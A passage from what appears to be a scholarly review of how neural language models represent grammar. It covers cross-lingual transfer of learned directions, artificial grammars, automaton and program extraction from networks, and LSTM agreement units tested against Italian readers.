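To test the model's own output instead of the probes' answers, Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed one feature at a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed the translation from present to past tense, or a pronoun from masculine to feminine, and seldom affected other concepts. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough. They also had to adjust the strength of the edit for each concept and language, and strong edits sometimes produced nonsense. They noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translation.

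Individual coordinates overlap much less than these features. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the 1% of coordinates in a Gemma model that responded most to agreement errors in each language. English and Russian shared 10% of them, and English and Chinese shared 2.2%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects and the test used other kinds of agreement. For subject-verb agreement alone, the overlap ranged from 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton. Across 57 languages, the overlap was higher for pairs with more similar syntax. These comparisons between languages involved no interventions.

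### Moving a direction from one language to another

The multilingual study that Boguraev and colleagues published in August 2026 is the most direct test so far. It covers fifteen languages and three constructions, though not every language has a suitable version of each:

| Construction | Sentence beginnings | Next word | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are | 12 |
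| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | 13 |
| Filler–gap dependency | I know that / what she saw | the / . | 7 |

The four models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, both built for more than 60 languages, and two sizes of Llama 3.2. All four did well on the sentences, and accuracy was at least 90% in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

The researchers used DAS to learn a direction in one language, then applied it to sentences in another. For example, a direction learned from "L'uomo" and "Gli uomini" ("the man" and "the men") might make "are" more likely after "The man near the cabinet". In every model and at every position in the sentence, this transfer was significantly stronger than the effect on random labels or on the other two constructions.

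Transfer was stronger within a language family, such as Romance or Slavic, only in some cases. For subject-verb agreement, directions worked better within the family at the preposition in all four models, but at the first noun in only two and at the second noun in only one. For pronoun gender, three models showed a within-family advantage at the name and the verb. Filler–gap dependencies showed no such advantage. When the researchers grouped languages by their patterns of transfer, the groups matched the families poorly.

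Typological distance, a measure of how much two languages differ in their recorded syntactic properties, was a better predictor of transfer. Transfer was weaker between more distant languages for all three constructions and at all nine positions tested. Boguraev and colleagues had also expected smaller models to share more across languages, because they have less room for separate mechanisms. They found no main effect of size at any position, although the effect of distance was somewhat stronger in larger models at three positions. The four models tested, with between one and four billion parameters, are too few and too similar in size to settle whether size affects sharing.

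Distance between languages combines many properties, so it doesn't show which ones matter. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) examined one property, whether a verb changes its form with its subject. They patched attention heads in six models and compared which heads mattered in 29 languages. Languages with such verbs were more similar to each other in which heads mattered than they were to languages without them. English, which marks only the third person singular in most verbs, was closer to the first group only in those cases, such as "she walks".

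This fits the idea that a model uses the same mechanism across languages that need the same operation. But where the verb form never changes, patching has little to restore, so the heads that seem to matter may largely reflect noise. The prompts also resembled grammar exercises ("Conjugation of the verb ... in present tense"), which a model might complete differently from ordinary sentences.

### What else could explain the transfer

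Multilingual models tend to represent a word and its translations in similar ways. A direction learned from Italian "è" and "sono" might therefore capture only the difference between words meaning "is" and words meaning "are". Boguraev and colleagues checked this by keeping the sentence beginnings and testing other verbs, such as "has" and "have". The directions still worked for subject-verb agreement, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation.

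The same check was inconclusive for filler–gap dependencies. Transfer to the new words was significantly stronger than transfer to unrelated words in only 4 of 12 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the small number of languages and to a measure that divides by the very large effects within each language. The English replacements, "a" and a comma, were also so similar to the original "the" and full stop that strong transfer would have been weak evidence. For pronoun gender, the researchers found no new words that were suitable across languages.

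Boguraev and colleagues also argue that directions linking only translations would not work better between similar languages. This argument is weaker, because similar languages have more related words, which may make translations easier to align. They also found that typological distance correlates with the proportion of related words and with vocabulary overlap. But shared vocabulary can't explain all of the transfer, because transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls.

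A direction could work for many words and still encode meaning instead of grammar. This risk is clearest for pronoun gender, since "he" after "James" may reflect only that James is a man. Grammar also allows "she", as in "Mary was powerful. James lied because she told him to." Chinese, Japanese and Korean appear only in the pronoun test, and all the languages in the other two tests are Indo-European, so the evidence for sharing across unrelated languages comes from the construction that depends least on a rule of grammar.

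To study grammatical number, researchers could use words whose number changes in translation. English "scissors" takes a plural verb, but German "Schere" takes a singular one, although both can name a single object. If a direction learned from English encodes grammatical number, the two words should fall at opposite ends of it.

None of the three controls rules out an effect of the matched templates. The sentences in different languages are close translations with their parts in nearly the same order, and the tests with new verbs reuse the same sentence beginnings. This is a serious concern because Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS directions failed on new English templates. Researchers could check for this effect by learning a direction from sentences with a prepositional phrase in one language and testing it on relative clauses in another.

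Joint training is another possible cause, because the languages in a multilingual model share its weights. *The Same But Different* (2024) reports that English and Chinese models trained separately use the same circuit for the same syntactic process, so joint training isn't always necessary. But the study covered only two tasks, and networks of similar design may solve a task in the same way for reasons unrelated to language. It also found that multilingual models use extra components for grammatical markings that only one of the languages has.

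The amount of training text in a language seems to matter less for transfer than one might think. In mGPT, the languages whose directions transferred well also tended to respond well to directions from other languages, and Boguraev and colleagues call these languages hubs. How much a language acted as a hub correlated with its average similarity to the other languages (0.59 to 0.85, depending on the construction). The correlation with the amount of text was only about 0.2 for two constructions, but it was 0.72 for pronoun gender. Each construction covered only 7 to 13 languages, so these figures are no more than suggestive, and a sample with more languages from outside Europe might have different hubs.

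### From shared mechanisms to human languages

A multilingual model has to fit dozens of languages into one set of weights, so using the same categories for several languages saves space. A child who hears only Basque gains nothing by using categories that also suit English. If Basque and English speakers do have a category in common, the reason must be how people learn or use language, or the history of the languages, and a multilingual model doesn't reproduce these conditions.

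The shared category may also be incomplete. Boguraev and colleagues point out that Arabic has a singular, a plural, and a dual, which is used for exactly two things. A direction learned from English could change Arabic verbs from singular to plural without showing how the model represents the dual. A linguist would need to know how it does so before saying the two languages have the same category of number.

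Bilingual speakers provide a way to test the hypothesis, since they store two languages in one brain. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compared multilingual models with recordings of brain activity. Disabling the parameters that matter mainly for one language made a model worse at predicting brain activity, most of all in native speakers of that language. This suggests a shared core with adjustments for each language, but a model can predict brain activity without using the same grammatical mechanism as the brain.

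Boguraev and colleagues propose a more specific test based on structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence pattern one has just encountered. After "The cook shows a hat to the boxer", people are more likely to say "gives a book to the nun" than "gives the nun a book". In bilinguals, the effect can cross from one language to the other. If the models are a good guide to bilingual speakers, priming should be stronger between languages whose directions transfer well.

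Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, ran the equivalent experiment on small models trained on English and one other language. Even with the amount of text controlled, priming was more reliable for Dutch and Spanish than for Polish and Greek, which are less similar to English. It was also more reliable from the other language into English than the reverse, whichever language the model learned first. In most human studies English is the second language, so an effect of English itself could be mistaken for an effect of learning order. A test on people should therefore include native English speakers who learned the other language later.

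## Networks trained on known grammars and networks rewritten as rules

When researchers fail to find a rule of English in a language model, it is hard to tell whether the model didn't learn the rule, the method missed it, or linguists described English incorrectly. Using an artificial grammar removes the last possibility, because the researchers write the rules themselves. They generate text from the rules, train a network on it, and check whether they can find the rules inside the network. The network may still produce the right strings by a different procedure, but the researchers know exactly which strings the grammar allows.

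With small artificial languages, researchers can also try the more ambitious test of writing an explicit replacement for all or part of the network and checking whether the replacement behaves the same way.

### A grammar with three words

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on strings from context-free grammars. In such a grammar, each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. The eight-word grammar is context-free. Their main grammars have seven levels, with a root at the top and three symbols at each level below. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, and the lowest level is the "words" 1, 2 and 3. In one grammar, the symbol 8 can become 1 2, 3 1 1 or 3 3 1, and 9 can become 1 1, 3 3 or 1 2 1.

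Most of the strings are about 200 to 350 words long, and they are hard to parse because short stretches are ambiguous. For example, the words 1 1 may be a complete phrase of type 9 or the end of a phrase of type 8 that began with 3. English is easier to parse. A grammar derived from the Penn Treebank produces sentences averaging 28 words, and models with about 100,000 parameters learned it, compared with 86 million in the main models.

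After training on nearly five billion words, the models could usually complete a string correctly from its first 50 words. The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the symbol above each word at every level of the tree. These are the accuracies for the hardest grammar, in per cent:

| Level | Standard GPT-2 | GPT-2 with relative positions | Fixed attention | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
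| 6 (just above the words) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

The training text contained only the lowest-level symbols, so the models learned the tree from these alone. A probe can identify a phrase from the activations of its last word and that word's immediate neighbours.

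### The resemblance to dynamic programming

The textbook way to parse with a context-free grammar is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. Let DP(i, j, a) be 1 if the symbol a can produce the words from i + 1 to j. For a rule a → b c, the program uses

DP(k, j, a) = 1 if DP(k, i, b) = 1 and DP(i, j, c) = 1 for some i between k and j

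For "The keys to the cabinet rust", a program that stores each phrase at its last word would take these steps:

1. At "cabinet", store that "the cabinet" is a singular noun phrase.
2. Look back to "to", and store at "cabinet" that "to the cabinet" is a prepositional phrase.
3. Look back to "keys", and store at "cabinet" that "The keys to the cabinet" is a plural noun phrase.
4. At "rust", look back to "cabinet", find the plural noun phrase, and combine it with the plural verb.

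A transformer that used dynamic programming would need attention from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase before it. Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern. After they subtracted the average attention for each distance between words, the heads still favoured the nearest ends of phrases. The researchers conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, but say that identifying the exact program is nearly impossible because it could be written in exponentially many ways.

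The fixed-attention model weakens this argument. Each of its heads averages over a set number of preceding words, whatever they are, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases. Yet probes recover the tree from it just as well. Its predictions are also closer to the grammar's true probabilities than the standard GPT-2's, with a divergence of 0.0011 against 0.0046, though it is a somewhat wider network. The model with relative positions does better still, at 0.0004, so flexible attention probably helps. But attention to the ends of phrases is evidently not necessary for learning most of the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li's argument rests on probes and attention patterns, and blocking attention between phrase ends would show whether the models depend on it.

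No one read a rule such as 8 → 3 1 1 from the weights either. The researchers trained the probes on labels from the grammar they had written, and their work produced no other explicit grammar.

Two further experiments made the artificial languages more like English. In one, each of the three lowest symbols stood for a large set of words, as "noun" does, and the model gave words from the same set similar vectors. In the other, the training text contained errors, and the models learned to continue a correct beginning correctly and to add more errors to one that already had them. English training text has errors too, so researchers who recover a grammar from a language model might have to separate it from what the model has learned about errors.

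### From a recurrent network to an automaton

A recurrent network updates its state, a vector, after each symbol it reads. A finite automaton works in the same way but has a limited number of states, so its behaviour fits in a table. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts such tables from networks trained to accept or reject strings. It uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample.

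Suppose a network accepts only strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The extraction begins like this:

1. The network accepts the empty string and "()", and rejects "(", ")" and "((". Nothing so far distinguishes "(" from ")", so L* proposes two states, one accepting and one rejecting. From the rejecting state, a closing bracket leads back to the accepting one. The automaton therefore accepts "))".
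2. The network rejects "))", which is the first counterexample. A closing bracket completes "(" but not ")", so the two need different states. The new automaton has three states and handles brackets one level deep.
3. The network accepts "(())" and the automaton rejects it. Since "))" completes "((", this string needs a state of its own as well.

The automaton now has four states:

| State | After "(" | After ")" | Accepts here? |
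|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing open | One open | Failed | Yes |
| One open | Two open | Nothing open | No |
| Two open | Failed | One open | No |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

In an actual run, Weiss and colleagues got the same first two counterexamples, and the next ones added further levels of nesting.

Equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed automaton accepts the same strings as the network, are the difficult part because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's possible state vectors into regions and treat the regions as the states of a second automaton. When the two automata disagree on a string, the researchers run the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample; otherwise the regions are too coarse, so they split one and continue. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but the process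 can end with two automata that match each other and still differ from the network.

For each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 runs on random automata with five or ten states, it recovered exactly the automaton used in training.

The bracket language is harder because no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. The extracted automata reached a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string accepted by a network that had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it accepted "25.net". When time ran out, the automaton extracted from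 this network had 134 states and its accuracy was close to chance. The method produces a compact description when the network has learned something compact, and otherwise tends to expose the network's mistakes.

The strings of the eight-word grammar need only a finite automaton with ten states, because prepositional phrases accumulate on the right and only the first noun affects the verb. Such an automaton would classify every sentence correctly, but it would not represent "to the cabinet" as a phrase or assign any structure. English as a whole needs more, because in sentences such as "The keys the guards the mayor trusts carry rust", the verbs match their subjects in reverse order, and no finite automaton can track this to unlimited depth. The networks that Weiss and colleagues studied also used alphabets of at most 38 characters, far fewer than the number of words in English.

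### Replacing sentence vectors with words in roles

Another approach is to replace only the part of a network that turns a sequence into a vector. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether such vectors are sums of fillers bound to roles. A filler is an item, such as "keys", and a role is its place in the structure, such as subject. Each has its own vector. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in f by every number in r, and the representation of the whole sequence is

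Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Take the invented vectors keys = (2, 1), cabinet = (0, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). With one row for each number in the filler, the nouns in two sentences give:

```
The keys scratch the cabinet       The cabinet scratches the keys

2  0                               0  2
1  3                               3  1
```

The first column holds the subject and the second holds the object, so the two sentences get different representations. If both nouns had the same role, the sentences would get the same representation, a "bag of words" that records which words occur but not their arrangement.

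The researcher chooses a set of roles, and a program fits the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear map to the network's vectors. To test the result, McCoy and colleagues replaced the original encoder with the fitted sum and left the rest of the network unchanged.

The first experiments used networks trained to repeat sequences of up to six digits. For a network that read from left to right, roles based on each digit's position from both ends reproduced over 99% of the sequences. Positions from the left alone reproduced 87%, positions from the right alone 11%, and a bag of words none. A network built around trees needed roles based on positions in those trees. When the task was to sort the digits, a bag of words did nearly as well as anything else (89%), presumably because sorting doesn't depend on the original order. These are close to complete replacements, and how much structure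 they need depends on the training task.

The method revealed much less structure in four networks trained on English sentences. In tasks that involved judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, a bag of words approximated the networks about as well as any set of roles. Structure helped more in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a network that reads sentences as trees, the replacement led to the same decision as the original in 76% of cases with tree roles and in 58% with a bag of words. All four networks compress a sentence into a single vector, so the result may not apply to modern language models, which keep a vector for every word.

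### Finding trees without choosing them first

McCoy and colleagues had to supply the roles, including any trees. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, searched for the tree that best fits a transformer's calculations. If a network builds a sentence from its phrases, its representation of "to the cabinet" should hardly depend on the words outside the phrase. So they computed each phrase's vector twice, once normally and once with attention to outside words blocked, and measured the distance between the two vectors. They added these distances over all the phrases in a possible tree and looked for a tree with a low total. They proved that the lowest total is an upper limit on the error of the tree-structured network that best approximates the transformer.

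The study applied this method to small transformers with two to six encoder layers, trained on three datasets that pair sentences or expressions with outputs such as logical formulas. Seven of eight encoders became more tree-like during training, and on two of the three datasets the trees moved closer to the known syntax. On one of those two, they were more accurate than trees from a probe trained on correct examples. In tests on two datasets, a model's degree of tree-likeness was a better predictor of its accuracy on new combinations of words than its accuracy on familiar kinds of input was.

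These results did not clearly carry over to learning from text alone. When Murty and colleagues trained five encoders to fill in missing words, as BERT does, none produced trees that moved closer to the known syntax. The datasets were small, so a large language model might behave differently. The method also depends partly on linguists' trees, because the researchers used them to choose the layer at which to start blocking attention. It returns an unlabelled tree for each sentence, and finding the tree for a new sentence requires running the transformer again.

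### Transformers that convert into Python

All of these replacements are approximations. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided the problem by restricting a transformer before training so that it could be converted exactly into code. They imposed three main restrictions:

- The residual stream holds a set of named variables, each in its own coordinates. Every component reads particular variables and writes a new one.
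- An attention head uses a table of which values match. It finds the nearest earlier or later position that matches and copies a value from it, or else counts the matches.
- The neurons work as a lookup table from input values to an output value.

Training starts with weighted mixtures of the possible choices and gradually sharpens each mixture into a single choice. The finished network then translates directly into Python.

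One small program completes strings such as "a1b2b2a" with the number that followed the final letter earlier in the string, in this case 1. A reader can see from the code how its two heads do this. The first copies each symbol to the next position, and the second finds a number whose copied symbol is the current letter.

On five of seven artificial tasks with inputs of at most 16 symbols, the best programs got more than 99% of the output symbols right. Ordinary transformers mostly did better on the artificial tasks, and their lead exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, with longer inputs and more symbols. Friedman and colleagues also trained a program to label the names of people, places and organisations in English news sentences of up to 32 words. It scored 76.1 on a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer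 and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its usual label. One readable part of the program makes it more likely to label a word as a place name after "at" or "In".

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) found that these scores overstated how well the programs performed. A program that ranked symbols by frequency got 83% of its output symbols right but only 16% of its complete answers. Better training examples and a larger model raised the share of fully correct answers to 58%. On the task most like a grammar, which used strings of two kinds of bracket, the best program labelled 96.5% of strings without an error.

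Readable code did help the researchers find and repair mistakes. One program, which counted how often each symbol occurred, had a perfect score on its test set but answered 6 when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code counted to seven correctly, but 7 was missing from its list of possible answers because no training example had needed it. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained models got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

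The ranking programs, by contrast, each had over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace the cause of individual wrong answers but did not recover the full algorithm. Such a program is explicit in that someone could apply it by hand, but it is too long and tangled to explain much. Chesi's demand for compression therefore matters even when the rules are written as code.

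*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports more concise results without first restricting the network. It recovers programs, often short ones, in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The programs come from small GPT-2-style models trained in the ordinary way on algorithmic tasks and formal languages.

### Rules for features in GPT-2

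The first step towards doing this for a model of English is to describe single parts of it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for when sparse features in the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads become active. Most of the rules are skip-grams, which require one kind of word at the current position and another kind somewhere earlier. For instance, one feature in the first layer is active mainly at "then" when "If" came earlier. Under absence rules, a feature is less active when a particular word appears earlier, and under counting rules, its activity depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

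About 100 skip-gram rules per feature described most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate cases where a feature was most active from cases where it was completely inactive. More than a quarter of first-layer features also seemed to need absence rules, which are hard to notice by reading text that activates a feature.

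A skip-gram over words can't express subject–verb agreement. The pattern "keys … cabinet" occurs in "The keys to the cabinet", which needs a plural verb, and also in "The man with the keys to the cabinet", which needs a singular one. A skip-gram could work if its first part were a "plural subject" feature instead of the word "keys", but then the explanation would depend on how the model computes that feature.

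### Programs for attention heads in Llama

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked with much larger models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, a summary of where an attention head attends in a set of simple stories, and prompted it to write a Python function that predicts the same attention weights from the text alone. They scored each function by the overlap between the real weights A and the predicted weights Â:

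overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. After one round of correction, the researchers compared every head with the whole library of programs and kept the best match. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was written for a different head, so a good match does not mean that the program captures what is particular to that head.

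They then replaced the real attention weights with the predicted ones, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Answers to multiple-choice questions did not get significantly worse until they had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

In GPT-2 and the Llama model, replacing heads with programs damaged word prediction less than removing the same heads altogether, at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable for roughly the first quarter of the heads. On the multiple-choice questions, removal did as little harm as replacement until it reached about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's. Many of the heads that are easiest to describe attend mainly to the first word of the text, and Hayes and colleagues think these heads contribute little. The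 programs seem to be useful mainly for the heads replaced later, which they describe less accurately.

Even the Llama result is far from a grammar of English. An attention program describes where a head gets its information, but the network's weights still determine what the head copies and what the neurons do with it. In GPT-2, the matrices that produce attention patterns contain a sixth of each layer's weights, so programs for a quarter of the heads replace about 4% of all layer weights. The programs also had access to spaCy, a software library that includes its own trained parser of English, and a short program that called the parser would leave most of the grammar inside another neural network.

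No set of these programs determines which sentences English allows, and the tests measured word prediction and question answering, not grammar. A more relevant test would be to write a program for the head in Pythia-1B that carries the subject's number and try it on sentences with attractors. To predict where that head attends, the program would have to distinguish the subject from the other nouns, the step the 18-neuron circuit leaves out.

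## Testing a network's mechanism on human readers

An older kind of network has a unit that seems to do part of what the Pythia-1B circuit leaves out, distinguishing the subject from the other nouns. The researchers who found this unit then used their account of the network to predict which verbs people would get wrong. Few studies have tried anything similar. According to *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (2024), most earlier work on agreement in networks tested whether the networks follow the rule, not whether their errors match people's.

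### Two units that store number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM can't look back at earlier words, so it has to store whatever it will need later. Each of this network's 1,300 units has a cell, which keeps a value from one word to the next:

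new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The network computes the candidate from the current word and its previous state. The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that at "keys" a unit has f = 0, i = 1 and a candidate of 0.9, so its cell holds 0.9. If f is 1 and i is 0 from then on, the cell still holds 0.9 after "cabinet", whatever the candidate was at that word.

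To find units that work like this, the researchers ablated all 1,300 units one at a time. Only two of the ablations consistently reduced agreement accuracy to about chance in the hard sentences. Without unit 776, accuracy after beginnings such as "The boys near the car" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy after "The boy near the cars" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing either makes little difference when the verb directly follows the subject.

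With the two number units excluded, a linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network, but only until the next noun. Ten of the other units switch to the number of whichever noun came last, and removing them damaged agreement in simple sentences. The network therefore tracks number over long distances with a few units, and over short distances with a more distributed system that ignores syntax.

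Something must keep the long-range units from overwriting the subject's number before the verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict, from the activity of the network's units, how many phrases are still open at each word, and then examined the units that contributed most to the prediction. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and then drops abruptly. Its exceptionally strong connections to the two number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, the settings needed to keep the subject's number.

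The evidence that unit 1150 controls the store comes mainly from these connection weights. Removing a group of such syntax units made agreement worse when other nouns came between the subject and its verb. But removing unit 1150 alone did not have the drastic effect of removing a number unit, so other units probably help control the store. The study doesn't explain how unit 1150 detects that a subject is still waiting for its verb. Even so, its account goes further than the Pythia circuit.

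### One store and two subjects

The small size of the store led to a prediction. Baroni (2022), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, illustrates it with a sentence like "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired". The inner verb, "like", agrees with "dogs", and the outer verb, "is", agrees with "kid". The network should process the sentence as follows:

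1. At "kid", the long-range units store a singular subject, and the syntax unit keeps them closed until the outer verb.
2. At "dogs", the long-range units are already in use. Only the short-range units register the plural.
3. At "toy", the short-range units switch to singular.
4. Before the inner verb, both systems hold a singular value, so the network should wrongly prefer "likes".
5. Before the outer verb, the long-range units release the number of "kid", and the network should correctly prefer "is".

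The inner verb, "like", should therefore be harder than the outer verb, "is", even though "like" is four words after its subject and "is" is eight words after its own. If agreement got harder with distance, "is" would be the harder verb.

The failure occurs only when two long dependencies are open at the same time. In "The kid says that the dogs near the toy like the ball", the first verb arrives before the second subject, so the store is free again. In "The kid that the dogs like is tired", the inner verb directly follows its subject, so the short-range units may be enough.

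Published explanations of the inner-verb error differ slightly. Baroni attributes it to the short-range system, which follows the nearest noun, "toy". The study that tested the prediction attributes it to the stored number of the outer subject, "kid". Both nouns are singular here, so both explanations predict "likes". Their predictions differ for "The kids that the dog near the toy", where the outer subject favours "like" and the nearest noun favours "likes".

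### Italian networks and Italian students

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) ran the test in Italian, partly because an existing Italian LSTM handled nested sentences better than the English one. They first checked that the mechanism wasn't peculiar to one network by examining 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing the two most important units reduced agreement accuracy to chance, on average, when the subject was plural and the noun after it singular. In 19 of the 20 networks, the leading unit stored number with the same pattern of gates. Seven of these units represented both singular and plural, using positive values for one and negative values for the other. The networks also had a few long-range units for grammatical gender.

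The ten training runs of Pythia-410M had little in common beyond the general steps. A more specific property recurred in the LSTMs, where very few units carry grammatical number. The prediction depends on this, because a network that spread number over hundreds of units might have been able to store the number of two subjects at once.

The researchers tested the networks and people on four sentence types, here in English translation:

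| Type | Example | Predicted difficulty for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | None |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | None |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | No firm prediction for the inner verb |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Poor on the inner verb, good on the outer |

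The researchers varied whether each noun was singular or plural and generated 4,096 sentences of each type for the network. They counted an error whenever the network gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one.

The participants were 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native speakers of Italian. Each read 540 sentences, shown one word every half second. In a third of the sentences, one verb had the wrong number, as in "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". Another third were correct, and the rest were fillers, many with errors of other kinds. The students pressed a key when they noticed an error, and the researchers counted how often the students missed a wrong verb.

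The main results concern sentences in which one subject was singular and the other plural:

| Comparison | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Successive sentences | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Harder verb in nested sentences | Inner | Inner |
| Does a longer inner dependency make mismatched subjects more harmful? | Yes | Not significantly |
| Inner verb in long nested sentences | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance (p = 0.028) |

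The network behaved as predicted. The researchers had also made two predictions about people. The first was that mismatched subjects would cause more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, and the results confirmed this for both long and short nested sentences. The second was that mismatched subjects would cause more errors on the inner verb when its own subject was further away. People made more errors in the longer sentences, but the predicted effect was not significant.

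The network and human readers differed most obviously on the long nested sentences. When predicting the inner verb, the network usually chose the form that agreed with the outer subject. People noticed the wrong verb slightly more often than chance, so they must have had some information about the inner subject.

### What the human errors support

The confirmed prediction is an achievement because it came from a network's internal mechanism and was about human readers. It also poses a problem for an established account of agreement errors. In percolation theories, a noun's number can mistakenly travel up the sentence tree to the phrase that controls the verb. In a nested sentence, however, the noun that interferes with the inner verb is the outer subject, which is higher in the tree, so its number would have to travel down.

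But the result doesn't show that people have a small store like the network's. Lakretz and colleagues discuss a rival theory in which readers retrieve the subject from memory when they reach a verb, and sometimes retrieve the wrong noun. A computer model of this theory takes longer on inner verbs than on outer ones because it also has to connect the relative clause to the noun it modifies. The researchers accept that the theory would predict more errors on the inner verb too, although nobody had yet simulated the errors. In that theory the error arises after the reader sees the verb, not before it as in the LSTM.

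The second prediction was better suited to distinguishing the LSTM's mechanism from others, because it depends directly on the division between a store with room for one number and a short-range system that fails when another noun intervenes. The human results did not confirm it. Baroni, who worked on both studies, writes that the results suggest people may also carry number with a sparse mechanism. The evidence for that is weak, since only the more general prediction succeeded.

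Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the network and people may differ in how many long dependencies they can handle at once, with a limit of one for the network and two for people. If so, people should fail on three. This would be hard to test, because sentences with that much nesting are almost impossible to understand for other reasons.

*What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) derives a more precise prediction for sentences with three subjects and three verbs, such as "The kid that the dogs that the cat chases like is tired". The long-range store should handle the outermost verb, "is", and the short-range units should handle the innermost, "chases", so the middle verb, "like", should be the hardest. If difficulty depended only on the distance between subject and verb, "is" would be the hardest.

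### The same errors in transformers

By the time of the human experiment, most researchers had moved on from LSTMs. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested eight transformers on the nested sentences. The six English models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. They made almost no errors on the inner verb in short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are". Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", brought all six below chance on that verb. The GPT-2 models stayed above chance on the outer verb. The two Italian models did badly even on short nested sentences, and the researchers considered them undertrained.

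This resemblance to the LSTM makes the human comparison harder to interpret. The LSTM fails because its store is already in use when the second subject arrives. In a transformer, an attention head can fetch the subject's number when the verb is due, so "keys" doesn't take up space needed for "man". Unless the transformers have learned a similar bottleneck, two different mechanisms produce much the same errors. People who make these errors could have either mechanism or neither.

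In the sentences where GPT-2 fell below chance, the outer subject ("keys") and the noun nearest the inner verb ("cabinets") are both plural, so those failures alone can't show which noun causes the error. Patching could show this in a transformer. If changing "keys" to "key" also changed the inner verb, the outer subject would be responsible. If only changing "cabinets" had this effect, the model would be matching the verb to the nearest noun.

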